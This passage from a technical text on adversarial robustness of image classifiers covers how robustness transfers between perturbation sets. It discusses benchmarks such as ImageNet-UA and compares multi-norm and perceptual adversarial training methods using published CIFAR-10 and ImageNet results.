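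## What happens when the attacker's set differs from the training set

The learners for unknown perturbation sets have guarantees, but most are impractical for image networks. Defenders therefore usually train against a single l_p ball and hope that the network also withstands other changes. Researchers call the set used in training the source set and the attacker's set the target set. If the source set contains the target set, the robust error on the target can't be higher than on the source. Otherwise, robustness may transfer only partly or not at all.

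### Two balls around a CIFAR-10 image

On CIFAR-10, the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 and the common l_2 ball of radius 0.5 each allow perturbations that the other excludes. An l_infinity attacker can change each of the 3,072 values by 0.031, which moves the image an l_2 distance of 1.74, or 3.5 times the l_2 radius. An l_2 attacker can change a single value by about 128 steps of an 8-bit pixel, while the l_infinity ball allows only 8.

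An l_2 perturbation of length 0.5 fits inside the l_infinity ball only if the attacker spreads it over at least 254 values, or 8% of the image. Random perturbations of this length nearly fit, because they change a typical value by about 2.3 steps and, on average, move only one or two of the 3,072 values by more than the allowed 8 steps. To get far outside the l_infinity ball, the l_2 attacker has to concentrate the change on a few values. A random point in the l_infinity ball is at an l_2 distance of about 1.0, twice the l_2 radius, so training on the l_2 ball leaves out most of the l_infinity ball.

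A linear classifier shows how training affects transfer. The l_infinity attacker lowers its margin by 0.031‖w‖_1, and the l_2 attacker lowers it by 0.5‖w‖_2. Suppose ‖w‖_2 = 1 and the classifier puts equal weight on k of the input values and none on the rest.

| Values with nonzero weight, k | Margin lost to l_infinity attacker, radius 8/255 | Margin lost to l_2 attacker, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
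| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 254 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.50 |

Training against the l_infinity attacker favours putting weight on few values, which can leave the classifier exposed to the l_2 attacker, while training against the l_2 attacker can leave it exposed to the l_infinity attacker's many small changes. Training against either one still gives some protection against the other, because the l_infinity attacker can do at most 3.5 times as much damage as the l_2 attacker, and the l_2 attacker at most 16 times as much as the l_infinity attacker.

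### Measured transfer

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained networks on one ball and tested them on larger sets. Besides l_p attacks, they used a spatial attack that moves pixels short distances and an attack that changes the image's colours. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both the source attack and the additional attack. The table gives the resulting accuracies for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

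| Dataset and source set | No attack | Source only | With l_infinity 12/255 | With l_2 1 | With spatial | With recolouring | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| ImageNette, l_2 0.5 | 88.9% | 85.0% | 0.0% | 79.1% | 1.3% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
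| ImageNette, l_infinity 8/255 | 80.6% | 49.6% | 32.4% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 49.6% | 25.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the l_infinity ball of radius 12/255 contains points up to an l_2 distance of 2.6 from the original image, and the network trained on the l_2 ball of radius 0.5 has hardly any accuracy at that distance. The network trained on the l_infinity ball loses about half of its robust accuracy against an l_2 attacker with radius 1. Spatial shifts reduce the accuracy of both networks far more because, like small rotations, they can move an image far outside either ball.

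Recolouring added no errors for the l_infinity networks, but this shows only that it succeeded on no image where the source attack had failed. The networks may still fail on many recoloured images.

At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, an l_2 perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by only a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. Training against such small perturbations reduces accuracy only slightly, but the resulting ImageNette network has no robustness to an l_infinity attack that can change each value by up to 12 steps.

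Robustness can transfer between norms much better in larger networks pretrained on millions of images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 40 such networks, fine-tuned on six small datasets against an l_infinity ball of radius 4/255. The tests covered unaltered images, the training ball, an l_2 ball of radius 2, an l_1 ball of radius 75, and common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. On two of the datasets, the best networks were more than 80% accurate in all five tests. The best combination of network and training loss averaged 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests.

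Those l_2 and l_1 targets are small compared with the training ball. Each image has 150,528 values, so the ball reaches an l_2 distance of 6.1 and an l_1 distance of about 2,360. An attacker can still leave the ball by concentrating the change on a few values, but an l_2 perturbation of length 2 stays inside if it is spread evenly over at least 11% of the image's values.

The tests also seem to have been lenient. The description in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggests that the evaluation program cycled through the available attacks and applied one to each image. If four attacks each fool the model on a different 30% of images, this procedure would give an accuracy of about 70%. An attacker who can try all four on every image would fool the model on more than 30% of them.

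*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also gives an average rank correlation of 0.80 between the five tests (0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones), which means that networks that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. This is limited evidence of transfer, because the ranks could agree perfectly even if every network lost 40 points on the l_1 test. A network that had learned the dataset better would also rank higher on everything, including unaltered images. The average ignores the sign of each correlation, so two tests that rank the networks in opposite orders would count as consistent.

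*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all built for an l_infinity radius of 8/255. On average, the networks' mean accuracy across several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their l_infinity accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm, usually l_1, was 23.5 points lower. If the baseline is their average leaderboard accuracy of 63.6%, accuracy falls to about 51% across the norms and 40% under the worst.

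There are several reasons not to rely on these figures:

- Talluri lists several radii for each norm, from 1 to 10 for l_1 and from 0.1 to 2 for l_2, without stating which radius or average each result uses.
- The l_1 results come from a single attack, so a stronger one might lower them.
- The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the experiment section gives 11.2 for that gap.
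- The worst-norm drop has a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, which is surprisingly small for networks whose l_infinity accuracies range from 43% to 71%.

A drop is plausible, because an l_1 attacker with radius 10 can change ten values from 0 to 1, each by 32 times what the training ball allows. But other attacks could probably reduce these networks' accuracy by more than 23.5 points. The experiment lists only l_p attacks, and when Dai and colleagues added a spatial attack to their tests, the accuracy of l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks fell to only 2% to 7%.

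### ImageNet-UA

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test suite called ImageNet-UA from attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. One of their reasons was that attackers adapt. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on older ads. The suite has six attacks, four of them new:

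| Attack | What the attacker optimises |
|---|---|
| L1 | Pixel values, within an l_1 ball |
| Elastic | A smooth field that shifts each pixel's position |
| JPEG | The frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store an image |
| Fog | The parameters of a program that draws fog |
| Snow | The brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes |
| Gabor | The orientation and other features of a striped noise pattern |

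Every attack uses gradients to find the most harmful version of its change. Kang and colleagues found that light snow chosen this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

These attacks have no common unit of size, so Kang and colleagues compare a network with the best accuracy they could get by training on the same attack:

1. For each attack, they choose six strengths. The weakest barely affect a network trained on that attack, and the strongest either reduce such a network's accuracy to below 25% or begin to confuse people.
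2. At each strength, they record the highest accuracy that any network trained on that attack achieves.
3. They add up the tested network's accuracies at the six strengths, divide by the sum of the recorded accuracies, and multiply by 100. They call the result the network's UAR for that attack.
4. They average the UAR over the six attacks to get the mUAR.

Suppose networks trained on Fog reach accuracies of 80%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 30% at the six strengths, and a second network reaches 70%, 50%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The accuracies sum to 360 and 180, so the second network's UAR for Fog is 100 × 180/360 = 50. The weakest strength alone would have given a score of 88, which is why the range matters. In one case, a network trained on l_2 attacks seemed to resist mild Elastic distortions well but failed on stronger ones.

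Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives results for training against perturbations bounded in the two usual norms, with radii in 8-bit pixel steps.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | UAR for l_infinity | UAR for l_2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l_infinity, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l_infinity, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
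| l_infinity, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l_infinity, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l_2, radius 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l_2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training on an l_p ball clearly helps against other kinds of attack, but increasing the l_infinity radius too far makes the network less robust to them. Going from radius 8 to 16 raises the l_infinity score but lowers the scores for l_2 and for the six held-out attacks. A defender who tested only on l_infinity attacks would choose the larger radius and get a network that is less robust to every other attack in the table.

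The l_2 network transfers better to l_infinity attacks than the l_infinity network does to l_2 attacks. This is partly because, at this image size, an l_2 ball of radius 2,400 contains the whole l_infinity ball of radius 6.2, while an l_infinity ball always excludes large changes to a few values. Dai and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNette, where the l_2 radius was far smaller, so which norm transfers better depends on the radii as well as the norms.

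Even the best mUAR in the table is well below the score a defender can achieve by knowing the attack. The best network against each attack in the study had a UAR above 80, and often above 90. l_2 training substantially improved the scores for every held-out attack except Fog.

Networks can also gain some robustness without training on attacks. AugMix, which trains networks on random mixtures of image edits, raised a standard network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. But the network's UAR for JPEG stayed at 1.8, so AugMix did not help against that attack.

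All these scores somewhat overstate robustness, because each attack tried to produce one randomly chosen wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task.

In a later version of the paper with the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues point out that most defences still use the same attacks for training and testing, although developers are unlikely to know every attack their systems will face. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on how defences can adapt to new attacks, the revised suite has 18 attacks outside the l_p balls. Its evaluation uses only 8 of them, at 3 strengths each, to limit computation.

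### A bound on the extra loss

Dai and colleagues also looked for a network property that would limit the damage from attacks outside the source set S. They assume that the target set T contains S. If the attacker's real set doesn't contain S, T can be the union of that set and S. They compare the average worst-case losses L_S and L_T instead of robust errors.

They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g that acts on those numbers. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

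V(h, N) = the average over x of [ max over x₁ and x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖_2 ].

This is the largest distance an attacker can create between the features of two allowed versions of the same image, averaged over images. It limits the extra loss as follows:

1. For an image x, let x_S be the perturbation in S(x) with the highest loss, and x_T the one in T(x). Both lie in T(x), so their features differ by no more than the largest difference over T(x).
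2. If g is σ-Lipschitz, its outputs for x_S and x_T differ by at most σ times as much.
3. If the loss changes by at most ρ times the change in those outputs, the two losses differ by at most ρσ times the difference in features.

Averaging over images gives

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ·V(h, T).

A learner that doesn't know T can't calculate the target variation, V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function s, which must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the learner might choose. The function must also increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, L_T − L_S is at most ρσ·s(V(h, S)). The learner can then reduce the bound by reducing the source variation, V(h, S), even without knowing s or T.

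For linear features, the geometry of the balls gives an expansion function directly. An l_2 ball of radius 0.5, made about 3.5 times larger, contains the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255. The variation of linear features grows in proportion to the radius, so s(v) = 3.5v works. In the opposite direction, where the l_infinity ball is enlarged to contain the l_2 ball, s(v) = 16v works. Dai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for l_p balls, with a condition on the weights that this scaling argument doesn't need.

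A neural network feature can vary widely over the target set even if it is constant over the source set. Suppose an input value is 0.5, the source set lets it move by 0.1, and the target set lets it move by 0.3. The feature 1000·max(0, z − 0.7) is zero everywhere in the source set but reaches 100 in the target set. An expansion function must satisfy s(0) = 0, so none exists for these two sets if the class contains every ReLU network.

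Trained networks may behave better than this. Dai and colleagues measured the source and target variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each source set. For all four source-target pairs they tried, a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This supports the method for similar networks and l_p targets. But they needed to know the target set to draw the line, and points for another network or target could lie above it.

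### When the bound is informative

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, changes by at most √2 times the change in the network's output scores. If h includes the whole network, σ is 1 and the bound is √2·V(h, T). If the scores move by an average of 0.2 over the target set, the loss can rise by at most 0.28. An average movement of 3 gives a bound of 4.2, which is larger than the loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

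A low target loss limits the robust error, because any misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average target loss of 0.2, for example, means the robust error is at most 29%. The defender needs both a low source loss and a small variation over the target to get such a guarantee. Low variation alone isn't enough, because a network that gives the same output for every image has no variation but is useless.

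The bound also predicts poorly which network will transfer better. For linear features, the slope is 5.2 from an l_2 radius of 0.5 to an l_infinity radius of 12/255, and 32 from an l_infinity radius of 8/255 to an l_2 radius of 1. The smaller slope suggests that the l_2-trained network should lose less, but on CIFAR-10 it lost 60 points while the l_infinity-trained network lost 23. The larger slope allows for features that depend on a single value, which image networks are unlikely to use. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may not predict the loss on unseen attacks well.

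The learner doesn't need a description of the target, but the guarantee holds only for targets with an expansion function, and has practical value only if that function grows slowly. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can't check either condition. *Position* similarly observes that, when a defence withstands one attack, there is little theory to show which others it will withstand.

### Training for low variation

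Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method called variation regularisation. It adds a second term to the loss of adversarial training, which for each image is

max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′ and x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖_2.

The first term is the usual worst-case loss. The second is the largest distance an attack program can find between the features of two perturbed copies of the image. The searches for both terms stay within the source set. The second term doesn't use the label, so the method penalises changes in the features even when they don't change the prediction. λ controls the strength of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training.

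The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Dai and colleagues. In the last two columns, the network must again withstand the source attack as well. WRN-28-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| Network and source set | λ | No attack | Source only | With spatial | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, l_2 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, l_2 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
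| ResNet-18, l_infinity 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, l_infinity 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WRN-28-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 0 | 85.9% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WRN-28-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 0.7 | 72.7% | 49.9% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

The gain on spatial attacks is striking because neither source set resembles them. Accuracy on the source set barely changes, so testing on it alone would have missed the improvement. But the method doesn't help in every case. For the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18, accuracy under the l_2 attack of radius 1 fell slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%.

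The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. The l_2 network lost only 3 points, but WRN-28-10 lost 13 and gained about 14 against all attacks together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an l_2-trained network lost 9 points and gained less than 3. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty smooths the decision boundary so much that the network can no longer fit some images. Training also takes more computation because it optimises two extra copies of each image.

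Regularisation makes the CIFAR-10 networks less fragile, but they still fail on more than 85% of images when the attacker can choose among all the attacks. The published values of λ for these experiments range from 0.1 to 1, and higher values generally increase robustness to the union of attacks but reduce accuracy on unaltered images. If a defender chooses λ by testing on the target attacks, those attacks are no longer unseen.

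### What a held-out suite can show

If a held-out attack succeeds using images that keep their labels, it disproves any claim that the network withstands that kind of change, such as a small spatial shift or light fog. A failed attack proves much less, even about the set it searches, and gives no bound for other sets.

Testing on more images doesn't show how a network will do against other attacks. A random sample of a thousand images gives a good estimate of how the network will do on new images under the same attack. But the attacks used in testing aren't a random sample of those a system will face. Even if they were, and the network withstood all six, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails against at most 39% of such attacks. With 18 attacks, the limit would be 15%. Real attackers look for an attack that works, so even a small share of successful ones may be enough for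 them.

An attack that is new to the network tests very little if every image it produces lies inside the source set, because the network has effectively trained on those images already. Dai and colleagues exclude such attacks by defining an unforeseen attacker as one whose set is strictly larger than the source set. An attack that meets this definition can still be only slightly harder to defend against than the original.

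Measured robustness also depends on how the evaluator combines results across attacks. For the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18 with regularisation, average accuracy over the four additional attacks is 31%. Accuracy is 19% under the worst of the four, and 13% when the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Averages of this kind, such as mUAR, are useful for comparing training methods. A defender who expects an attacker to choose freely should look at the per-image figure, which cannot rise as the evaluator adds attacks.

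Held-out attacks are most informative when the defender can describe how they differ from the source set. If a network trained on an l_2 ball resists Elastic and Snow but not Fog, the defender has some evidence about which changes barely affect the network's features. A new attack that moves pixels smoothly may then be less worrying than one that lowers the contrast of the whole image. However, this inference relies on similarity between attacks, and no theorem supports it.

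Publishing a suite also makes it easier to tune defences to it. For this reason, Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six attacks. But a researcher who tries twenty training methods and publishes the one with the highest mUAR has also used those attacks to build the defence.

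## Training on several, learned or perceptual sets

Networks trained on a single l_p ball often fail against attacks from outside it, so one remedy is to train on a larger set. A defender can list several sets, define one by a measure of visual similarity, learn one from examples of altered images, or start with one set and add others as attacks appear. All of these methods reduce what the defender has to foresee, but a larger set can be harder, and sometimes impossible, to withstand.

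### Two sets that no classifier can withstand together

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe a simple task in which robustness to l_infinity perturbations rules out robustness to l_1 perturbations. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

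Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A classifier can use the sign of x₀ or the sign of the sum of the weak features.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | l_infinity attack, radius 0.04 | l_1 attack, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The l_infinity attacker can shift all the weak features a little but can hardly change x₀. The l_1 attacker can reverse x₀ but can hardly change the sum. No other classifier does better against both, for the following reason:

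1. The l_infinity attacker takes an input labelled +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look like those of an input labelled −1, while x₀ still equals +1 with probability p₀.
2. The l_1 attacker takes an input labelled −1 and reverses x₀. Now x₀ equals +1 with probability p₀, while the weak features still look like those of an input labelled −1.
3. The altered inputs have the same distribution in both cases but different correct labels. The classifier's error rates on them therefore add up to 100%.

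The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the two robust errors add up to at least 1. Their average is therefore at least 1/2, and a classifier that always returns +1 achieves 1/2.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l_infinity noise combined with small rotations and translations. The features form a grid, and the attacker can hide x₀ among the weak features by moving it to one of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49. If a classifier ignores all N positions, it relies on weak features that the l_infinity attacker controls. The average robust error is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N.

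These distributions are much simpler than real images, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The conflict they measured on photographs was much milder.

### Worst-case and average losses

A classifier has union robustness if it classifies correctly under every perturbation in several sets. Combining one robust network per set doesn't guarantee this, because an ensemble of two classifiers that each withstand one kind of perturbation may withstand neither. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained single networks with two methods, both of which run a separate attack for each set on every training image. The "max" method trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, and the "avg" method trains on all of them and averages the losses.

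If three attacks give losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, max trains on the loss of 2.0 and avg trains on their mean, 0.83. Max matches union robustness more closely, since an attacker who can choose freely will use the third attack. Avg trains on every perturbation the attacks produce. Either method multiplies the computation needed to generate attacks by the number of sets.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an l_infinity radius of 4/255 and an l_1 radius of 7.8. The network trained only on the l_infinity set had a robust accuracy of 71.0% on that set, and the network trained only on the l_1 set had 66.2% on its own. If robustness to one set did not conflict with robustness to the other, a single network could have reached 66.2% on the union. Max training reached 61.1% on the union and avg training 59.4%. The network trained on l_1 alone already reached 53.1%, while the l_infinity network reached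 16.4%.

The networks trained on both sets classified every attacked training image correctly, so the shortfall arose on new images. Robust overfitting may therefore explain part of the shortfall, in addition to any real conflict between the sets.

### Attacks that mix the sets

A union can also leave out perturbations that an attacker could easily produce. For example, combining half of an allowed rotation with half of the allowed l_infinity noise may give a perturbation that lies in neither set. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures, in which the attacker gives a share β of the budget to one kind of perturbation and 1 − β to the other.

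| Dataset and sets | Accuracy on the union | Accuracy against mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_infinity and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity and l_1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

For a linear classifier, mixing attacks from two l_p balls is no more effective than using the stronger attack alone. If the two attacks can lower the margin by at most a and b, a mixture that gives the first attack weight β can lower it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which never exceeds the larger of a and b. Networks behave roughly like linear classifiers close to an image, which fits the small drop in the last row. Rotations don't add to the input in this way, so a defender who expects them has to specify whether attackers can combine them with noise.

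### When the training attack fails

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained against l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks together and reached a union accuracy of only about 50%. Part of the problem was gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer provide the information that gradient-based attacks need, but the network is still not robust.

Most MNIST pixels are black (value 0). To resist l_infinity noise of size 0.3, the networks learned first-layer units that ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can raise a single pixel past that threshold and activate the unit. But the unit's gradient is zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The networks therefore looked robust to l_1 and l_2 attacks during training, but gradient-free attacks later fooled them. Adding a set to the training objective helps only if the attack used in training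 can search that set properly.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single search called multi steepest descent, or MSD. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take one candidate step for each norm, and project each candidate onto the ball for that norm.
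3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and continue from there.

MSD's search can move from one ball to another, which separate attacks can't do. Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max, with radii of 0.03 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of its training runs gave a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the max runs exceeded 40%.

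In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) tested the same CIFAR-10 network with stronger attacks and measured 41.4% instead of 47.0%. Their l_infinity radius of 8/255 is slightly larger than 0.03, which may explain a little of the difference. When they trained all the methods themselves, max and MSD performed almost equally.

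### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, leaves out the l_2 attack. The reason is easy to see for a linear classifier with weights w and margin m. If it withstands both other attackers, then

ε_∞‖w‖_1 ≤ m and ε_1‖w‖_∞ ≤ m,

where ε_∞ and ε_1 are the two radii. The square of ‖w‖_2 is at most ‖w‖_1 times ‖w‖_∞, so ‖w‖_2 is at most m/√(ε_1ε_∞). The classifier therefore also withstands l_2 perturbations up to √(ε_1ε_∞). With radii of 12 and 8/255, this is 0.61, which is more than the usual l_2 radius of 0.5. (Croce and Hein's exact formula gives 0.618.)

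The rule also holds well in experiments on neural networks, which aren't linear. During max training, the l_2 attack was almost never the strongest of the three. A ResNet-18 trained with E-AT, without any l_2 attacks, had an l_2 robust accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 68.7% for one trained only on l_2 attacks.

E-AT runs one attack per batch of images, so an epoch (one pass over the training data) takes about as long as in ordinary adversarial training. It samples each attack with probability proportional to the network's recent error rate against it. If the l_1 attack has recently succeeded on 60% of images and the l_infinity attack on 40%, E-AT uses l_1 in about 60% of batches.

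The table gives Croce and Hein's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The times are for one graphics card.

| Training | No attack | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| l_2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 153 |
| l_1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | 195 |
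| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy on the hardest set, which here is the l_infinity ball. Max comes within 4.1 points of the network trained on that ball alone and is 3.6 points less accurate on unaltered images. Those losses seem small compared with the gain in l_1 robustness, from 6.3% to 48.6%. E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than Max's, but it takes about a third of the time.

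E-AT can also fine-tune a network that is already robust to one norm, which makes it practical for large networks. Croce and Hein started with a large CIFAR-10 network that had an l_infinity robust accuracy of 65.6% and a union accuracy of 8.1%. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy to 51.2%, the best they knew of in 2022, but lowered l_infinity accuracy to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of one network from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 68.0%.

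Starting from an ordinary network works much worse. After three epochs, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a union accuracy of 29.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered images had fallen from 94.4% to 66.6%.

Whether E-AT can leave out l_2 depends on the radii. On MNIST, the usual radii of ε_∞ = 0.3 and ε_1 = 10 give √(ε_1ε_∞) = 1.73, which is less than the usual l_2 radius of 2. E-AT reached only 56.4% l_2 accuracy, while a method that picks one of the three attacks at random for each batch reached 65.7%.

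### Merging specialised networks

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, argue that a single network handles conflicting objectives badly and that separate networks should learn them. One version of their method trains one copy of a network on l_infinity attacks and another on l_2 attacks. A third, global copy learns from neither directly. After each step, its weights become

0.999 × (its old weights) + 0.001 × (a weighted average of the two specialists' weights).

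From a certain point in training, the specialists periodically restart from the global weights, which keeps them from drifting too far apart. Another version adds a specialist for unaltered images. Only the global network makes predictions, so prediction takes no more computation than usual, but training has to update every specialist.

Wang and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods, between the two norms and between robustness and ordinary accuracy. They also prove that the merged network has a lower expected error if the specialists are well trained. However, none of the three versions trains on l_1 attacks. In Croce and Hein's experiments, training on l_infinity alone gave 59.7% accuracy against l_2 attacks but only 6.3% against l_1. Combining l_infinity and l_2 is therefore much easier than combining all three.

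### A set defined by visual similarity

Even a long list of norms and rotations omits many changes that people would hardly notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover all of these changes with one set. They used LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network processes each image. At every position in every layer, it produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects there.
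2. The program scales each list to length 1 and divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer.
3. It joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x).
4. The distance between x and z is ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖_2.

The perturbation set U(x) contains every z within a chosen distance of x. Suppose a layer has 64 positions and two features, and the responses at each position are scaled to unit length. If the responses at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the scaled responses change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a difference of 0.28. This adds 0.035 to the distance if nothing else changes, while the same change at all 64 positions adds 0.28. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) adds nothing, because both scale to (0.6, 0.8).

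Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, is ordinary adversarial training with an attack that searches this set. Projection onto the set is difficult, so the strongest attack of Laidlaw and colleagues instead maximises

(classification loss) − λ · max(0, d(x, z) − ε),

where d is the LPIPS distance and ε its limit. The attack adjusts λ until the result stays within the limit. PAT uses a faster version.

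Either a separate network or the classifier itself can measure the distance. If the classifier measures it, the perturbation set changes during training. The classifier could then, in principle, lower its loss by making harmful images count as distant rather than by classifying them correctly.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five attacks it had not used in training: l_infinity, l_2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring. When the attacker could choose any of the five for each image, PAT's accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on l_2 attacks and 0.5% for training on l_infinity attacks.

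However, Laidlaw and colleagues describe l_p and spatial perturbations as nearly contained in the perceptual set. The result is therefore better evidence that one distance can replace a list of five attacks than that PAT withstands perturbations outside its set.

They also asked people to judge how noticeable seven kinds of perturbation were at several strengths, and found that LPIPS agreed well with the answers. Defenders can therefore use LPIPS as a common scale for choosing the radii of different attacks. But LPIPS may agree with people on typical perturbations and not on those an attacker has optimised. Their strongest attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy, so a classifier can withstand a list of familiar attacks and still be severely weak elsewhere in the perceptual set.

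### PAT against training on several norms

Croce and Hein compared PAT with multi-norm training on eight CIFAR-10 attacks that none of the methods had used. Five came from ImageNet-UA. The other three changed 18 pixels, a square patch, or a frame around the image. The table shows accuracy on three of these attacks, averaged over all eight, and when the attacker can choose among the eight for each image. The common corruptions involve no attacker.

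| Training | No attack | Common corruptions | 18 pixels | Fog | JPEG | Average of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 71.6% | 0.1% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity only | 81.9% | 72.6% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| l_1 only | 83.5% | 75.0% | 40.9% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| PAT | 82.6% | 76.9% | 23.3% | 53.5% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
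| Max | 80.1% | 71.3% | 35.1% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 71.3% | 39.5% | 34.8% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

E-AT withstands all eight attacks on about twice as many images as PAT. With 1,000 test images, this gap is too large to be chance, though the gap between E-AT and max could be. Since E-AT uses only two l_p balls, this result weakens the case for PAT as a general defence.

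The comparison isn't entirely fair to PAT, which used a different network architecture. Laidlaw and colleagues also exclude visible patches from the perceptual set, so some of these attacks test PAT on changes it was not designed to withstand. PAT does better than E-AT on fog and common corruptions, where it has the highest accuracy in the table. Every l_p-based method is worse than ordinary training on fog, so training on several norms can make a network less robust to a change unlike those it was trained on.

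### Different limits for foreground and background

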